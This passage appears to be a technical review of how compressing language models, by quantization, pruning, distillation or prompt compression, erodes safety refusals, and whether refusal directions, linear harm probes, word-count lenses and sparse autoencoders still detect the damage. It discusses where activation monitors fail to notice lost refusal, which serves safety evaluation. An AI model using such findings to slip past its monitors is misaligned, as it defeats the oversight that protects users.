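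In Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation across 14 builds was −0.54 (p = 0.047), but the build with doubled error doesn't fit the trend. Its compliance fell the most, by 17.8 points, yet its projection fell by 0.33 instead of rising. That build also predicts text much worse than the original, so the direction may no longer have its usual effect in it.

### Four internal measures of dangerous builds

Kadadekar looked for internal signs of danger in the six original models and their 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. A longer technical report, Banterhearts' *Mechanistic Safety Probing Under Quantization* (2026), gives the results for each build. The measurements used 100 harmful prompts, plus 100 harmless ones where a measure needed a contrast. They did not use generated replies.

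| Measure | Result in the 11 compressed builds | Difference between hidden-danger and other builds |
|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | rose in 4 of 5 AWQ builds, fell in 5 of 6 GPTQ builds | p = 0.61 |
| Cosine with the original refusal direction | 0.980 to 0.999 | p = 0.61 |
| Calibration drift | followed entropy almost exactly | p ≥ 0.79 |
| Error in safety-associated neurons | 1.39 times the error elsewhere, on average | p = 0.98 |

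Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible first tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, it rose by 0.07 nats under AWQ and fell by 0.39 under GPTQ, though both builds lost more than 60 points of refusal. If refusal were failing because the choice of first token had become less certain, entropy should have risen in both builds. Entropy doesn't depend on which token is likely, so a model that refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1 has the same entropy as one with the two numbers swapped, even though their decision margins have opposite signs.

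Calibration, the third measure, is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The prompts had no correct first token, so Banterhearts used entropy in place of accuracy. The third measure adds little to the first, because the shifts in confidence and entropy had a correlation of −0.99.

The cosines are more informative because they can be compared within one model. GPTQ rotated the refusal direction slightly more than AWQ did in all five models that had both builds. Kadadekar reports refusal loss under both methods for three of these models, and GPTQ caused the larger loss in only one. Mistral-7B had the best-preserved directions, with cosines of 0.999 and 0.998, but its refusal still dropped by 16 and 12 points.

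For the fourth measure, "safety-associated neurons" are the 5% of coordinates in a layer's hidden state whose average value differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization error was larger in these coordinates in every build, by a factor of 1.19 to 1.55. The factor was lowest for phi-2 under GPTQ, which lost 55 points of refusal. Part of the excess may reflect scale, because coordinates with a wide range of values can easily have both large contrasts and large absolute errors. Comparing these coordinates with equally variable ones outside the top 5% would test this.

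Banterhearts calls the damage to these neurons necessary but not sufficient for a loss of safety. The results support only the claim that it is not sufficient. Every compressed build had the damage, so they cannot show whether refusal would fail without it.

The statistical tests are weak. They compared seven hidden-danger builds, which lost refusals but kept their quality, with four other builds, all Qwen2.5 models. Two of those four, the 1.5B builds, had lost both quality and safety, so half the comparison group was also unsafe. The correlations used the score for changes in refusal wording as the outcome, not the loss of refusal. Kadadekar gives the sample size as 17, but the p-value for the cosine matches a sample of 11, for which only a correlation of about 0.60 or more is significant. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 1B are better evidence than these p-values that the measures can miss a large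 loss of refusals.

None of the four is a change in projection. The cosine comes closest, but it would not detect a shift that affects harmful and harmless prompts equally, like the one in the two-dimensional example.

### Are models with weak refusal directions more vulnerable?

Banterhearts did find that one internal quantity, the length of the difference in means, seemed to separate the groups. It averaged 19.0 in the seven hidden-danger builds and 54.9 in the other four (p = 0.036). The proposed explanation is that a weak refusal signal leaves less room for error before the model stops refusing.

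| Model | Length of the difference in means | Loss of refusal under GPTQ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.7 | 68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.7 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.7 | 12 |
| Phi-2 | 72.3 | 55 |

Phi-2 is a serious problem for this explanation because it had the longest vector of the six models and still lost 55 points. The Qwen2.5 models had vector lengths of about 50 and 60, and the 1.5B model lost safety under both methods.

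The statistical support is also weaker than it looks. A rank test comparing seven builds with four gives p = 0.036 one-sided, but 0.073 two-sided. Both versions treat the AWQ and GPTQ builds of a model as independent, although their lengths are nearly the same. In effect, the test compares two Qwen2.5 models with four others, and the two groups could differ for many reasons.

Lengths from different models aren't directly comparable, because some models have larger activations throughout. A length of 5 could be a strong signal in a model whose activations vary little from prompt to prompt. A fairer measure of strength would be the ratio $\rho$ that Varshney used for the noise floor, which is the distance between the averages divided by the scatter around them.

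Within a model, the length barely reflects the effect of compression. Quantization changed the length by at most 2.3%. In the AWQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, it grew by 0.6% while refusal fell by 62 points. So the length might help identify fragile models before compression, but it can't explain why a particular build fails.

Kaya's shifts are small compared with these lengths. In Llama 3.2 3B, a change in projection of 0.13 is about 1% of the distance between harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen2.5-3B wasn't among the six models, but if its distance is between those of the smaller and larger Qwen models, the drop of 0.80 is less than 2% of it. Both figures assume that the two studies used comparable layers and that Kaya's direction has length one. Shifts this small could flip the model's response only to prompts that were already close to the boundary, where a small change in any other part of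 the activation might matter just as much.

### Compressing the prompt instead of the model

Much larger shifts appear when the prompt is compressed. Context compression uses an encoder to turn a long text into a short series of vectors, which the language model takes as input in place of the text. People normally compress documents this way and leave the user's question as ordinary text. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed the whole request instead, so the model received a harmful question only as compressed vectors. Like rounding the key-value cache, this leaves the model's weights unchanged.

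The experiments tested two kinds of encoder. ICAE always produces the same number of vectors, while ARC produces more for longer texts. An automatic judge counted refusals on 156 harmful prompts held out of training.

| Model | Encoder | Refusal of ordinary prompts | Refusal of compressed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
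| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Nguyen and Lin then measured projections in the two ICAE models. At each layer, they fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the model will refuse from the activation at the last prompt token, and used its weights as the refusal direction instead of the difference in means. On ordinary harmful prompts that the model refused, the average projection was strongly positive in every layer. On compressed prompts it fell to negative values, close to those of prompts that the model doesn't refuse.

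In Mistral-7B, projection and refusal seem closely linked, unlike in the quantized models. In Llama 2, the projection also collapsed, but the model still refused 85.9% of the harmful prompts. If the sign of the projection determined refusal, Llama 2 should have answered most of them. This mismatch may arise because Nguyen and Lin fitted the regression only to ordinary prompts. Compressed vectors are a different kind of input and could shift the projection for reasons unrelated to refusal.

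The pair also restored refusals by editing the compressed vectors. They encoded each training prompt twice, once as written and once with an added remark that it violates the model's safety guidelines, and averaged the differences between the two encodings. Adding this average wherever a small classifier detected harmful intent raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 20.4% to 67.3%. The rate without compression was 62.7%. Doubling the added vector raised the compressed model's rate to 81.2%.

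This shows that the model can still refuse compressed prompts when it gets a strong enough cue. The edit adds a general warning instead of restoring what the encoder removed, so it can't establish that the lower projection caused the lost refusals. Because the model itself is unchanged, the result is evidence about a missing refusal signal, which is a different fault from the rounding errors in a quantized model.

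### Too few builds or the wrong measure?

Small samples explain some of the weak tracking in quantized models. Rough 95% intervals for Kaya's two correlations run from −0.78 to +0.09 for Qwen2.5-3B and from −0.83 to −0.01 for Llama 3.2 3B, so either correlation could be strong or close to zero. Only Llama's p-value is below 0.05, but that doesn't show that the projection tracks refusal in Llama and not in Qwen2.5-3B. The builds also aren't fully independent, since several contain scaled or reversed copies of the same error.

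Testing each build on more prompts wouldn't improve the estimate much. In Qwen2.5-3B, sampling error accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in compliance shifts among the builds, and removing it would strengthen the correlation from −0.44 to about −0.50. A better estimate would need more builds with unrelated errors.

But more builds wouldn't remove the conflict between Qwen2.5-3B's two tests. The average drops have narrow intervals, −0.87 to −0.74 with the opening supplied and −1.50 to −1.34 on jailbreak prompts, and the larger drop clearly didn't have the larger effect. This suggests that the problem is the measure, since an average change in projection doesn't account for how close each prompt was to the boundary. A single direction also misses the other parts of the activation that influence refusal, including the additional refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues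 found in uncompressed models.

A prompt-by-prompt test could help separate these two gaps. Kaya has a projection and a label for each prompt in both the original and the build. If the effect runs through the refusal direction, the prompts that flipped to compliance should mostly be those that started with a weak projection and then lost more of it. If they started no weaker and lost no more than the prompts that kept their labels, most of the change in replies probably came through something other than the refusal direction.

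## Can probes show what a compressed model no longer recognises?

A compressed model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Neither the reply nor a lower projection onto the refusal direction shows which. Researchers try to find out with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the prompt from a model's activations.

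### Frozen and retrained probes

A linear probe for harmful requests computes a score from the activation $x$ at one layer and position,

$$s(x) = w^\top x + b,$$

and labels the request harmful if the score is above zero. To train it, a researcher runs a few hundred labelled prompts through the model, records the activations and fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, usually by logistic regression.

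A probe can test a compressed build in two ways. A frozen probe scores the build's activations using the $w$ and $b$ fitted to the original model, which shows whether those values still work. A retrained probe uses new values fitted to the build's activations, to test whether the information can still be read from them.

Suppose harmful prompts have activations near (4, 0) in the original model, harmless ones lie near (0, 0), and the probe is $w = (1, 0)$, $b = -2$. If compression moves the harmful group to (0, 4), the frozen probe gives both groups a score of about −2 and classifies everything as harmless. A retrained probe with $w = (0, 1)$ separates the groups, so the layer still encodes the difference, but along another direction. If compression moves the harmful group to (0, 0) instead, no probe at that layer can separate them.

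Like a probe, the model's later layers depend on where the information is in the activations. Training fitted their weights to the original model's activations, and ordinary quantization doesn't refit them to the compressed model's. So when only a retrained probe works on the compressed model, the information is still present, but the later layers may no longer respond to it properly.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

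Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three chat models encode harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. A chat model's template adds a few marker tokens after the user's request. Activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the request, even when the model went on to answer it, and mainly by whether the model would refuse at the last marker token. Removing the markers lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

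To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, the group appended a question to each request, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which sounds like a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions represented harm, both should have changed the answer.

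Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their activations at the end of those requests still grouped with the activations for harmful requests almost as strongly as before. Compression could likewise make a model fail to refuse harmful requests that it still recognises as harmful.

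Later work also finds that the two signals are distinct. *HARC* (2026) reports that they diverge in certain layers in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model and finds that harm is readable in the middle layers, while the later change that accompanies refusal has a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction. But how the two signals connect may vary between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the activations between matched requests and found that refusal depends on a narrow harm signal in OLMo-3 7B but seems to draw on broader moral content in Llama 3.1 8B.

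### Quantized models

Most probe studies report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if three harmful prompts score 3, 2 and 0.5 and three harmless ones score 1, −1 and −2, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

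In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and applied them after 12 kinds of change to the models. The four tasks were detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal data, and telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Duan tested six layers and trained five probes for each, on different subsamples of the prompts. The changes that involved fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

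| Change to the model | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit rounding (LLM.int8(), NF4) | 480 | −0.0021 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.0059 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.0062 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.0374 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.0381 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
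| LoRA on a 4-bit model | 240 | −0.0571 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization had little effect on the frozen probes, but fine-tuning often damaged them. Even then, the information usually survived. In 42 tests, retraining the probe on the changed model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the changed model's activations back to the original's, and counted all 111 damaged tests as repaired. That criterion was lenient, requiring only that a probe recover half the lost AUC or reach an AUC above 0.70, but the detailed results for harmful requests and personal data show nearly full recovery. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations prompt by prompt.

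The 840 quantization tests come from only seven builds, two of Gemma and five of Qwen2.5-7B, with 120 tests on each. Duan does not report refusal rates for these builds. Kadadekar found large refusal losses under AWQ and GPTQ, but in other models. So Duan's probes may have stayed accurate because the seven builds had lost little safety.

The probes also read the last token of the formatted prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly encode refusal. The labels describe the request, even in the task Duan calls "refusal-compliance", which uses a benchmark's labels for safe and unsafe requests. A probe at that position could therefore score well by detecting the coming refusal instead of the harm in the request. Running a second probe at the last token of the request would help distinguish the two.

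### Distilled models

Distillation moves activations much further than rounding does. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harm probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to models that DeepSeek had trained from those bases on the outputs of its larger R1 model. The distilled models are the same size as their bases, so this tests the effect of distillation training, not of a reduction in size.

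The direction between safe and unsafe prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010 on XSTest, the test of exaggerated caution. A simple model explains part of this. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, and their averages are $d'$ spreads apart, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

and for two equal round clouds of activations, a rotation by $\theta$ leaves the frozen probe with a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation $d'$. A turn of 35 degrees would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.89. The 15-degree turn that Varshney measured in a 4-bit model would lower it to about 0.92. Tsatsos's probes kept even more of the separation than this predicts, possibly because some of the rotation was in directions they ignore.

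He also tested how much the probes depend on alarming words. XSTest contains harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, so a keyword detector should do badly on it. The best text-only classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. On prompts from OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal, the text classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. So a harm probe can rely partly on vocabulary, and a compressed model could preserve that signal while losing a finer distinction.

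On OR-Bench, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After distillation, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68%. Their AUC on the benchmark changed by only −0.015 to +0.042, so distillation affected the ranking of prompts less than the scores themselves.

A frozen probe can't run on a student whose activations have a different number of coordinates from the teacher's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) gets around this by replacing each activation with its angles to the activations of several hundred shared example prompts, so that every model has the same coordinates, one per example. Probes for unsafe replies reached AUCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on two datasets when trained and tested on the same model. When transferred to another model, with the source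 model chosen by its results on other models, they reached 0.864 and 0.836. Some transfers failed even though a probe trained on the second model could still read the property, so a failed transfer doesn't show that the second model lacks the information.

### Offset and attenuation

AUC can stay stable despite a change that matters. Varshney distinguishes an offset, which adds the same amount to every score, from attenuation, which weakens the signal but not unrelated variation.

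For example, suppose harmful prompts have a signal of +1 and harmless ones −1, and unrelated features of each prompt raise or lower that signal by 0.8.

| | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUC | Accuracy with threshold at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8, 0.2 | −0.2, −1.8 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Offset of −1 | 0.8, −0.8 | −1.2, −2.8 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Signal halved | 1.3, −0.3 | 0.3, −1.3 | 0.75 | 50% |

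Moving the threshold to −1 restores perfect accuracy after the offset. Halving the signal, however, makes a harmless prompt score above a harmful one, so no threshold classifies all four prompts correctly.

To tell the two apart, one can plot the build's score for each prompt against the original's and fit a straight line,

$$s_b = \alpha + \gamma\, s_o.$$

In the example, the offset gives a slope $\gamma$ of 1 and an intercept $\alpha$ of −1, while halving the signal gives a slope of about 0.70 and an intercept of 0. The slope stays above 0.5 because the unrelated part of each score didn't shrink. Varshney gives the general relation as $\gamma = 1 - c(1 - g)$, where $g$ is the fraction of the affected component that remains and $c$ is that component's share of the variance in the scores. The slope therefore falls when the signal is attenuated, but by less than the signal does.

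Varshney simulated both changes on 1,200 artificial data points with 64 coordinates.

| Simulated change | Slope | AUC | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, refitted threshold | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 | – |
| Large offset | 1.00 | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 | 91% |
| Component cut to 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 | 17% |
| Component cut to 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 | 37% |
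| Offset and cut to 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.759 | 0.648 | 0.685 | 43% |

The last column compares the refitted threshold with a fully retrained probe. The offset brought accuracy close to chance without changing the AUC, and refitting the threshold alone restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Refitting the threshold helped much less with attenuation. These are constructed cases, so they show what an AUC can fail to detect but not how often real quantizers cause either fault.

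For Duan's builds, the small changes in AUC make strong attenuation unlikely but give no evidence for or against an offset. An offset could also matter for refusal, because a uniform drop in the refusal signal can make a model comply with borderline prompts without changing the AUC of either a frozen or a retrained probe. Kaya's average drop of 0.80 in the refusal projection of Qwen2.5-3B could be an offset, attenuation or both. Regressing the build's projections on the original's, prompt by prompt, would distinguish these possibilities.

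### Danger words before the first token

*Silent Alarm* measures danger recognition without training a probe on labelled prompts. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation could lead the model to say later. For each layer $l$, a matrix $J_l$ describes how a small change in the residual stream at that layer changes the final residual stream, on average. Multiplying an activation by $J_l$ and applying the model's usual conversion to tokens gives a ranking of the vocabulary.

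At the last token before the reply, the protocol counts how many of the top 100 words at each layer are on a fixed list of 170 "safety" words. It adds the counts over all layers and uses AUC to measure how well the total separates 313 forbidden requests from 320 harmless ones with alarming wording. The study included four ordinary chat models, a Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed, and another with extra safety training, called SafeRL. A separate grader model scored the replies for harm.

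| Model | Safety AUC at 16 bits | Change at 8 bits | Change at 4 bits | Harmful replies, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | +0.001 | 0.000 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | +0.001 | −0.041 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | +0.001 | −0.004 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | +0.001 | −0.006 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, SafeRL | 0.976 | +0.001 | +0.003 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
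| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | +0.011 | +0.086 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

At 8 bits almost nothing changed. At 4 bits only Qwen3-1.7B had a clear drop, and the share of harmful replies didn't rise in any of the models. The results therefore can't show whether the measure works as an early warning of lost safety, which is the use the study proposes. They also can't confirm its claim that quantization's main danger is a growing readiness to comply. In the three ordinary Qwen3 models, words associated with compliance did shift towards the forbidden requests at 4 bits (their AUC rose by 0.038 to 0.048), but compliance itself didn't increase.

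The safety list also mixes words associated with recognising danger, such as "dangerous" and "illegal", with words associated with refusal, such as "cannot" and "apologize". The protocol reads these words where Zhao and colleagues found refusal, so the low AUC of the model without a refusal direction may mean that it isn't preparing to refuse, not that it can't recognise danger. This model's AUC rose after 4-bit rounding, and the study suggests that the rounding partly restored recognition. But the AUC rose because the average number of safety words fell further on harmless requests, from 19.1 to 13.5, than on forbidden ones, from 18.5 to 15.2. The model's refusal rate stayed at zero.

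When Qwen3-4B was compressed to 4 bits, the number of safety words on forbidden requests fell by 18%, from 442 to 364. The AUC barely changed because the count on harmless requests fell as well. The model's refusal rate rose slightly, from 70.6% to 72.8%, so even this large fall in the count didn't predict a loss of refusal.

### When a probe finds information the model doesn't use

Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3 7B, which lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero. A probe could still detect moral content in the activations with 100% accuracy, and the model's moral judgements hardly changed. A retrained harm probe can therefore work well on a compressed build that has completely lost the ability to refuse.

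A probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the property it is meant to detect. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe of the same kind on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. The difference in accuracy between the two probes is called selectivity. If a harm probe scores 95% and its control scores 90%, most of that 95% could come from memorisation. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that linear probes tend to be more selective than more flexible ones.

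Random labels don't detect when a probe relies on a real but irrelevant difference between the classes, such as length or topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in two ordinary language models that write out their reasoning, where a probe could succeed just by detecting an activation's position in the chain of reasoning. One of its controls gives every activation at the same position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can do from position alone. Another shuffles the true labels within each position. For harm probes, one could apply the same controls to groups of prompts that share a topic or an alarming word.

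Selectivity can mislead when comparing an original model with a compressed build. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as on the probe. If rounding makes random labels harder to memorise, selectivity can rise even though the build represents harm no better than the original does. Studies should therefore report accuracy on the real and control tasks separately for both models. Control tasks also test only what the probe has learned. Finding out whether the model uses the same information requires changing the activations and observing the replies.

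## Can sparse autoencoder features show which concepts were damaged?

A probe tests only for the property labelled in its training data, so one trained to detect harmful requests won't show whether a build still recognises role-play or a request for private data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few components, called features, from a list of thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, so comparing them before and after compression might show which concepts a build has lost.

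### From an activation to a list of features

An SAE works in two steps, which Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, write as

$$h = \sigma(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D.$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer vector $h$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of its entries to zero. Each remaining entry gives the strength of one feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of $W_D$. Training minimises

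$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), which it uses for both encoding and decoding. The dot products of the activation (10, 1) with these directions are 10, 1 and −6.8. Setting the negative value to zero leaves strengths of 10, 1 and 0, and the decoder returns 10 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (10, 1). If compression changes the activation to (10, 0), the second feature's strength falls to 0. If that feature responds to role-play, the SAE shows which concept was lost, even though the cosine between the original and compressed activations is still 0.995. Pan and colleagues argued that the standard refusal direction blends several features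 of this kind, and an SAE could in principle separate them.

Researchers usually label an SAE feature by reading the text that activates it most strongly, so a label such as "role-play" is an interpretation and can be wrong or too narrow.

### Feature survival under quantization

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M on the same Wikipedia text before and after rounding their weights. One SAE, trained on the original model and then frozen, read both sets of activations. For each feature $j$, Duan computed the Pearson correlation between its strength $x_t$ in the original and $y_t$ in the build over all tokens $t$:

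$$c_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_t, y_t)}{s_x\,s_y},$$

where Cov is the covariance and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of strengths.

A feature counted as "survived" if its correlation was above 0.9, "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and "damaged" if it was below 0.5. For example, a feature with strengths of 0, 0, 4 and 8 on four tokens in the original and 0, 3, 1 and 8 in the build has a correlation of 0.78, so it counts as degraded. If the build's strengths are instead 0, 0, 2 and 4, the feature is half as strong but its correlation is 1, so it counts as survived. This is because correlation, like cosine similarity, does not change when every strength shrinks by the same factor.

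The table gives the results for Gemma. Duan measured perplexity both on separate blocks of 256 tokens and with a sliding window that gives the model more context.

| Bits per weight | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Change in perplexity, blocks | Change in perplexity, sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.62% | +0.82% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.65% | −6.49% |
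| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +3.99% | −3.45% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.72% | – |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.08% | – |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7% of its features degraded. This is the study's main evidence that a build can pass a perplexity check after its features have changed. But the original Gemma's perplexity was strangely high, at 458.5 on blocks and 46.4 with the sliding window. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports a similarly strange 410 for Gemma 2 2B on the same text collection, but only 17.7 for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. The way both studies fed text to Gemma may have made its predictions worse, and a model that starts out predicting this badly could improve by chance when compressed.

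Pythia's perplexity rose at every step, so the improvement occurred in only one model, under unusual conditions. In both models, though, a small change in perplexity can accompany a good deal of feature change. In Pythia at 7 bits, for example, perplexity rose by 2.3% and 13.7% of features degraded.

The survival rate depends on the cutoff and the layer. In layer 4 of Pythia at 6 bits, 62.4% of features survived with the cutoff at 0.9, but 80.1% would survive at 0.8 and only 44.4% at 0.95. In layer 2 of the same build, 99.95% survived.

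Duan used four statistics of the original model to predict which features would survive 6-bit rounding, with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. The best single predictor was peak activation, the highest strength a feature reaches on any token. In Gemma, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter.

A simple noise model explains most of this. If rounding adds independent noise to a feature's strength, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and the strength itself varies with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, the correlation is

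$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_e^2/\sigma_x^2}},$$

which is above 0.9 when $\sigma_e$ is less than about $0.48\,\sigma_x$. Features with high peaks usually vary more, so the same amount of noise lowers their correlation less. "Survival" is therefore partly a measure of how loud a feature was to begin with.

### The same features fail under pruning

Duan also pruned both models by magnitude, removing about 17% of the weights, so that their perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit builds. Of the features that failed to survive rounding, pruning or both, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma failed to survive both. For unrelated sets of the same sizes, those shares would be about 24% and 37%.

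The Gemma result is even stronger than it looks, because the overlap could not have reached 1. Rounding degraded 48.7% of the features and pruning degraded or damaged 61.4%, so the highest possible overlap was 48.7/61.4, or 0.79. Pruning degraded or damaged practically every feature that rounding degraded.

This makes feature survival less promising as an explanation of lost refusals. In Kaya's builds, refusal shifts depended on the pattern of the rounding error and tended to reverse when the pattern was reversed. Feature survival seems to depend mostly on the feature and hardly on the pattern. In the noise model, reversing the noise leaves the correlation unchanged, so two builds with opposite noise could have the same survival rates while one became more compliant and the other less. The average signed change in a feature's strength on harmful requests would distinguish them, but Duan doesn't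 report it.

Two design choices also limit how far the results apply to deployed chat models. Duan used round-to-nearest with one step size for each output of a weight matrix, rather than GPTQ, AWQ or the small groups of weights in Kaya's builds. Larger groups make rounding coarser, so 12.4% is probably too pessimistic for a typical 4-bit build. Duan also counted only features that fired on more than 0.1% of the Wikipedia tokens, which left 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384. Wikipedia articles contain few harmful requests, so the features that matter most for refusal may be among the 9,240 left out.

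### Pruning methods that respect the activations

In 2025, Gupte and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of Gemma 2 2B and compared the original SAE with a new one trained on the pruned model. In the residual stream at layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations and the new one explained 88.3%. But when they replaced the real activations with each SAE's reconstruction, the original SAE changed the model's predictions less, as measured by KL divergence (0.114 against 0.219). They concluded that retraining is often unnecessary, at least for interpreting models pruned this way.

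Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain why the pruning method matters. If pruning changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, the activation it produces changes by $\delta = \Delta W\,x_{\text{in}}$, and the SAE's reconstruction error satisfies

$$\lVert x' - f(x') \rVert \le \lVert x - f(x) \rVert + (1 + L)\lVert \delta \rVert,$$

where $x' = x + \delta$, $f$ is the SAE and $L$ limits how fast its output can change with its input. The average squared size of $\delta$, which they call perturbation energy, is

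$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta W\,x_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top\big), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[x_{\text{in}}x_{\text{in}}^\top\big].$$

In the earlier Wanda example, the first weight is 0.2 with an input of norm 30, and the second is 0.5 with an input of norm 1. Deleting the first adds $(0.2 \times 30)^2 = 36$ to the total squared change over the sample text, and deleting the second adds 0.25. Magnitude pruning ignores $\Sigma$ and deletes the first. Wanda uses the diagonal of $\Sigma$. SparseGPT approximates the full expression and adjusts the remaining weights as it prunes.

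Magnitude pruning harmed frozen SAEs the most when half of Gemma 2 2B's weights were removed. The table shows averages for the middle layers, where the losses were generally largest. The last column measures whether removing features linked to a misleading cue, such as gender, still makes a classifier rely on the intended property, such as profession.

| Model | Score for preserving predictions | Variance explained | Score for removing a misleading cue |
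|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.305 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.778 | 0.130 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.240 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.828 | 0.210 |

Magnitude pruning barely changed the first score but cut the last by more than half. So an SAE can look intact on average even when interventions on its features no longer work properly.

The theory predicts the gap between magnitude pruning and the other two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, but not which of those two does better. SparseGPT approximates the perturbation energy most closely, yet Wanda preserved more of the SAE's performance on most measures in this model. Local perturbation energy was also lowest in the middle layers, even though they were damaged most. Gupte and colleagues suspect that errors from earlier layers accumulate there. In a preliminary test, they pruned early layers less and later layers more while keeping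 the average at 50%. This lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 under Wanda and from 141 to 98 under SparseGPT.

### Is the feature damaged or has the autoencoder misread it?

Like a frozen probe, a frozen SAE can't distinguish a feature that the build has lost from one that has only moved.

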